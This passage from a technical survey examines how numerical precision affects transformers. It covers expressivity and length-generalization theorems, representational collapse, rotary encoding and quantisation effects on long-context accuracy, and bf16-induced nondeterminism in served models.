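Comparing the assumptions requires languages that a network can recognise under one but not the other. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes two versions of a transformer that stores its values in a constant number of bits. One also rounds to a constant number of bits inside attention, and it recognises only the past-only class. The other keeps about log n bits inside attention, which resembles bf16 storage with fp32 sums. It recognises exactly the languages of C-RASP, a formal language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts.

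*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of languages that each depend on a number k. COUNT_k contains the strings with more than k a's. MAJ_k also requires more a's than b's. PARITY_k contains the strings with an even number of a's and at most k a's.

| Language | Constant precision in attention | log n bits in attention | Trained networks on longer strings |
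|---|---|---|---|
| COUNT_k | possible | possible | much better than on PARITY_k |
| MAJ_k | impossible | possible | much better than on PARITY_k |
| PARITY_k | possible | possible | poor, even for k = 50 |

The good results on MAJ_k match the second version's prediction, but they don't contradict the constant-precision theorem, which only implies failure at some input length.

Neither version predicts the failure on PARITY_k. The language is expressible under both, because with at most k a's there are only finitely many counts to check. Zetzsche and colleagues explain the failure by the length of the shortest formula. A formula for COUNT_k only has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits, while the formula for PARITY_k has a size polynomial in k. They prove that a language in either of the two fragments of C-RASP they study can be learned from a number of training strings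 exponential in the size of its formula. That number is polynomial in k for COUNT_k and MAJ_k but exponential for PARITY_k. These are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the failure on PARITY_k but don't prove that it had to happen.

At limited lengths, a larger formula can also make up for lower precision. Zetzsche and colleagues show that any C-RASP formula can be converted into a constant-precision formula that is correct on strings up to a chosen length n. The new formula's size is polynomial in n and in the size of the original. A constant-precision network can therefore compute majority on strings of up to 500 symbols, but it has to be larger than a network that can count, and may be harder to learn.

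### How much training data a test needs

A network can fail on long strings because its training strings were too short to rule out a wrong rule. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate how long the training strings should be for constant-precision transformers without position vectors. For any two such networks, there is a length C such that if they agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. If the training strings are shorter than C, the theory does not guarantee that a network that fits them has learned the right rule.

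Above C, the number and the length of the strings trade off. If a network has fitted N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of size s, then with high probability

```
error on longer strings  ≤  constant / (N · a(K))
a(K) = chance of at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s
```

With two symbols and C = 15, a(15) is 1 in 32,768 and a(30) is about 0.57. Doubling the length of the training strings from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number required by a factor of about 19,000. In experiments by Henry and colleagues with a fixed number of training tokens, longer strings often worked much better than more strings. Their theorem assumes an idealised learner, such as one that draws random weights until the network fits all the data, so it does not apply directly to ordinary training.

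Higher precision makes this guarantee harder to get. Henry and colleagues show that any general value for C must grow at least in proportion to the number of values in the number format, and float32 has about 4.3 billion. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) has a similar result for an idealised single-layer network. One term in the training length it proves sufficient grows exponentially with the number of bits p. More bits allow a network to compute more functions, so the training strings must rule out more wrong ones. For transformers that keep log n bits inside attention, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the network has seen enough data.

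The training strings in Li and Cotterell's tests had at most 40 symbols, which is probably far too short for any such guarantee in float32. The networks still learned every language in the past-only class, which suggests that training tends to produce simple rules, a tendency the worst-case bounds do not reflect.

### A rounded model and the best low-precision model

Rounding a trained network tests only one set of weights, and other weights can often compute the same function while being much less affected by rounding. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a clear example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its loss on held-out text (lower is better) rose from 4.55 in fp32 to 6.68 with bf16 weights and arithmetic. With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic the loss was 4.56, so rounding the weights alone barely raised it.

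The problem was in the logits, the scores from which softmax computes the probability of each possible next token. They shared a large offset, with a median of 1,061, while the top two logits typically differed by 0.73. Near 1,061, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 8 apart, so rounding often erased the order of the best candidates.

In exact arithmetic, an offset shared by all logits doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. Subtracting the average row of the output matrix from every row would remove that offset, and bf16 could then represent the differences between the top logits far more accurately. Researchers who only rounded Pythia-70M would attribute a loss of more than two points to bf16, but a different choice of weights could probably avoid much of that loss.

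## Measurements on deployed language models

Full-size models such as Pythia-70M may do worse in a narrower format because of their particular weights, so tests on them don't show what the best possible weights could do in that format.

### Representational collapse

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied texts that end in a repeated token. They proved that if position information fades with distance, adding one more copy of the token changes the final token's vector less and less as the text grows. With a fixed number of bits, the vectors with and without the extra copy eventually round to the same one, so the model has to give both texts the same answer. They call this representational collapse.

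The effect is easy to calculate for one head that attends equally to m prompt tokens with value p and n digits with value v. One more digit changes its output by

```
m · (v − p) / ((m + n) · (m + n + 1))
```

With a ten-token prompt and 50 digits, the output changes by 0.27% of the difference between v and p. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so the stored output may not change.

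Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, how many 1s a sequence contained and compared its last-layer vectors with and without an extra 1. At about 50 1s, the difference was close to machine precision. The vectors converged more slowly when the sequence mixed digits. This fits the calculation, because the extra digit then differs from the average of the digits before it, and the change shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/n². In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit also kept the vectors apart.

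A larger model, Gemini 1.5, was also tested on copying and counting. When asked for the last digit of a long run of ones followed by a single zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. Its counts quickly became less accurate as the sequences grew, and from about 100 ones onward it often answered 100.

Precision probably did not cause the Gemini failures. Barbero and colleagues did not vary the number format in these tests, and accuracy improved a lot when the prompt included a hint that the last digit was not necessarily a 1, though the format presumably stayed the same. Finding one zero among 300 ones doesn't need many bits either, since a head that scores the zero 10 points above the ones gives it 98.7% of the weight. In the counting tests, collapse would make neighbouring counts indistinguishable, which doesn't explain a preference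 for 100. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model makes a rough estimate instead of counting, and 100 is probably a common number in its training text.

### Rotary positions in bf16

In exact arithmetic, attention with rotary position encoding depends on the distances between tokens but not on their absolute positions, so numbering a text from 16 instead of 0 should change nothing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 50 texts of 4,096 tokens and shifts of up to 2,000 positions. Their software calculated the rotations in fp32 and then rounded the rotated queries and keys to bf16 for the attention kernel.

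The attention weights changed with the shift in bf16 but not in fp32, so the number format caused the change. Most of the change came from the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew as text length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens. The effect in bf16 was much smaller with random parameters than with trained ones, possibly because trained models often have unusually large scores for the first token, which make the same relative error larger in absolute terms.

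The effect on accuracy is less certain. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 128K-token sequences of several documents each, with a mask that kept the documents separate. The position numbers either continued through the whole sequence or restarted with each document, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. On RULER, a benchmark that consists largely of finding facts in long texts, restarting raised the score from 64.3 to 65.8 at 128K tokens and from 70.9 to 73.3 at 64K. With a different mix of training data, the gains at these lengths were below 0.2 points.

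Each score is an average over five checkpoints from the end of a single training run, so chance could explain gains of this size. Wang and colleagues treat the link to bf16 as a hypothesis, which an fp32 training run could test. Their proposed fix, a shared first token for all documents, raised LLaMA-3-8B's score from 34.0 to 51.5 at 128K tokens. However, the baseline used ordinary attention across all documents, so the gain may have little to do with rounding.

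### Quantised weights and activations

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compared five quantisation methods against bf16 on Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen-2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B). They used three benchmarks with inputs of up to 128K tokens and two that required long answers. They did not vary the format of the key-value cache.

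| Method | Weight bits | Activation bits | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | below 1 |
| GPTQ-int8 | 8 | 16 | below 1 |
| AWQ-int4 | 4 | 16 | 1.8 |
| GPTQ-int4 | 4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| BNB-nf4 | 4 | 16 | 6.9 |

The losses with 4-bit weights grew with context length. On RULER, all methods were close to bf16 at 8K tokens. At 64K and 128K, the 8-bit methods lost less than 5 points, while average losses with 4-bit methods reached 23 points at 128K.

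The 4-bit methods, like Feng and colleagues' int4 tests, quantize only the weights, so the constant-precision theorems don't explain this pattern. FP8 is the only method in the table that also quantizes the activations, and it had one of the two smallest losses.

The number of bits is also a poor predictor of which model will fail. On a multilingual retrieval test at 64K and 128K tokens, nf4 lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5 72B's by 0.6. Llama-3.1 8B lost 30.7 points on RULER with nf4, yet on the multilingual test its nf4 version scored highest of its quantised versions.

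Training length is a possible confounder because Qwen-2.5 needs YaRN to read more than 32K tokens, but the bf16 versions used YaRN too, and Llama-3.1, which does not need it, generally lost more. The quantisation recipe probably matters more. The standard GPTQ-int8 recipe noticeably reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B, and Mekala and colleagues restored it with a modified recipe that used the same number of bits. AWQ also uses sample texts to decide how to round, while nf4 does not, which may account for part of the gap between them.

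Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the rotary encoding might accumulate over long texts. This seems unlikely to explain the differences from bf16, because quantising the weights doesn't change the rotations.

### Quantised key-value caches

Storing the cache in fewer bits rounds the keys and values of every earlier token, so it affects the two long sums more directly than storing the weights in fewer bits does. Several studies vary only the cache precision. In the table, the first score in each pair is for the quantised cache and the second is for a 16-bit cache. The Qwen3-8B question-answering results come from *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026), whose method is called HQMQ. *KVLinC* (2025) tested KIVI, an earlier method, on Llama-3.2-3B.

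| Model | Cache | Task | 4K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | simple int4 | question answering | 43 / 73 | 16 / 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | HQMQ, 4.89 bits | question answering | 72 / 73 | 60 / 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KIVI, 2.46 bits | RULER average | 76.7 / 92.5 | 70.3 / 88.1 |

With simple int4 rounding, the gap grew from 30 to 44 points when the text length doubled. HQMQ, which encodes small groups of values together and uses slightly less than one extra bit per value, almost eliminated the gap at both lengths. On a harder task that requires combining several facts, HQMQ scored 8 points higher than fp16 at 4K and 8 points lower at 8K, so differences of that size may be noise.

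The KIVI average combines very different task scores. At 4K tokens, KIVI scored 99.0% on the simplest retrieval task but only 20.2% on one that requires finding a long identifier among many similar ones, where fp16 scored 98.4%. At 8K, KIVI's score on the harder task fell to 5.6%, while its score on the simplest was 99.4%.

The longest series is for a 2-bit cache. *WUSH-KV* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's retrieval accuracy fell from 97.4% at 4K tokens to 76.9% at 32K and 57.3% at 128K. Some of the decline beyond 32K may not be due to the cache. *D-Quant* (2026) notes that Qwen3-8B was trained on contexts of only up to 40K tokens, and that extending the context to 64K and 128K by itself lowers its scores.

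Better 4-bit caches lose much less accuracy. *UltraQuant* (2026) reports 99.38% on RULER for both its 4-bit cache and bf16. In *CarrierKV* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote up to 32K tokens of reasoning per problem on six benchmarks. It averaged 54.6% with a bf16 cache and 51.1% to 52.6% with three 4-bit designs.

Storing the key-value cache in 8 bits usually makes little difference to model quality. *FP8-RL* (2026) used an fp8 cache for text generation during reinforcement learning and kept everything else in bf16, and validation accuracy stayed close to that of the bf16 run. But *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) found that an fp8 cache raised a Qwen2.5 model's perplexity from 6.27 to 231, and the model solved only 1.6% of a set of maths problems. The perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose by less than 1%. The collapse occurred in Qwen2-family models when the first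 layer's cache had no special protection. This suggests that the cause was a few extreme values in that layer rather than a shortage of bits for long sums, which would not affect only one layer of one model family.

### Why losses can grow with length

In many of these measurements, loss grows with length, as expected from a precision limit like those in the theorems. But random errors in the attention scores can also make loss grow with length, even if the format has enough bits at every length.

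Suppose a head is looking for one token whose score is 14 above all the others. Rounding adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the other scores. On average, this multiplies their combined weight by e², or about 7.4, because errors upwards add more weight than errors downwards remove. The share of attention left for the right token is then roughly:

| Tokens | Exact scores | Scores with errors |
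|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| 131,072 | 90% | 55% |

The same errors reduce attention by 2 points in the short text and by about 35 in the long one. Rounding the weights also causes errors in queries and keys, so this mechanism could apply to weight quantisation. Under this mechanism, the size of the errors matters more than whether the format has log2 n bits, which would explain why a better quantiser with nearly the same number of bits can remove most of the loss. However, these studies did not measure the errors in the scores, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

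### Different answers to the same prompt

The same prompt often produces different text under greedy decoding, even though the model always picks the token with the highest probability. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together.

When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a long sum among several cores and then add the partial sums. Splitting changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. It can happen in matrix multiplication, attention and the normalisation steps between them.

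The sums are mostly in fp32, where a change of order may affect only the last digit. Storing the result in bf16 can make that difference much larger:

```
fp32 sum, first order     1.0039061   →   bf16   1.0000000
fp32 sum, second order    1.0039064   →   bf16   1.0078125
```

The two sums lie on either side of the midpoint between neighbouring bf16 numbers, so rounding turns a difference of about 0.0000002 into one of nearly 0.008. Later layers then start from different values.

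Such differences matter most when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave both about 46.6%, with "have" slightly ahead. In the first run, the two logits differ by 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could account for the change. Once the runs choose different tokens, they continue from different texts.

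Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, with two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, outputs diverged on over 90% of MATH500 problems in bf16, but on only 2.2% in fp32. Keeping the weights in bf16 but doing all calculations in fp32 brought the rate below 3.4%. The rounded weights are the same in every run, so they do not cause the divergence.

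The model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 points in bf16, equivalent to just under three problems, and zero in fp32. When Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 64 answers per problem and averaged the results, the standard deviation across configurations was 0.37 points in bf16 and 0.74 in fp32. Low precision makes individual answers less repeatable, but these figures don't show that it lowers average accuracy.

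Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how the GPU schedules its threads. Researchers at Thinking Machines disagree and argue that an ordinary forward pass is repeatable as long as the batch is the same. When they repeated the same bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times, they got identical results. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware between runs, so their measurements are compatible with this claim.

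Thinking Machines also wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to *The Unseen Variable*, an article about their work, Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts in 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt with the standard kernels, while all 1,000 were identical with the new kernels. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the new kernels make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that their results still depend on the type of GPU.

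### More than one function

The expressivity theorems treat a transformer as a single function from input strings to outputs. A served model's output can also depend on the batch size and the hardware, which the user neither sees nor controls. Each fixed configuration still computes one function, and a theorem can apply to it if its arithmetic matches the theorem's assumptions. But different requests from the same user may be computed by different functions.

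Rounding differences between configurations can change a single yes-or-no answer only if they are at least as large as the output's margin from the decision threshold. Chiang's definition of recognition with a margin therefore suits served models better than one that accepts any positive output.

Long chains of thought give rounding more chances to change the text. If the top two scores are close enough for rounding to flip one token in 1,000, about 63% of 1,000-token outputs will diverge, and nearly all 10,000-token outputs will. The final answers can still agree, since different reasoning can lead to the same result. The theoretical constructions prevent these flips by keeping large gaps between scores, as Brösamle and Eckstein do, but ordinary training does not guarantee such gaps.
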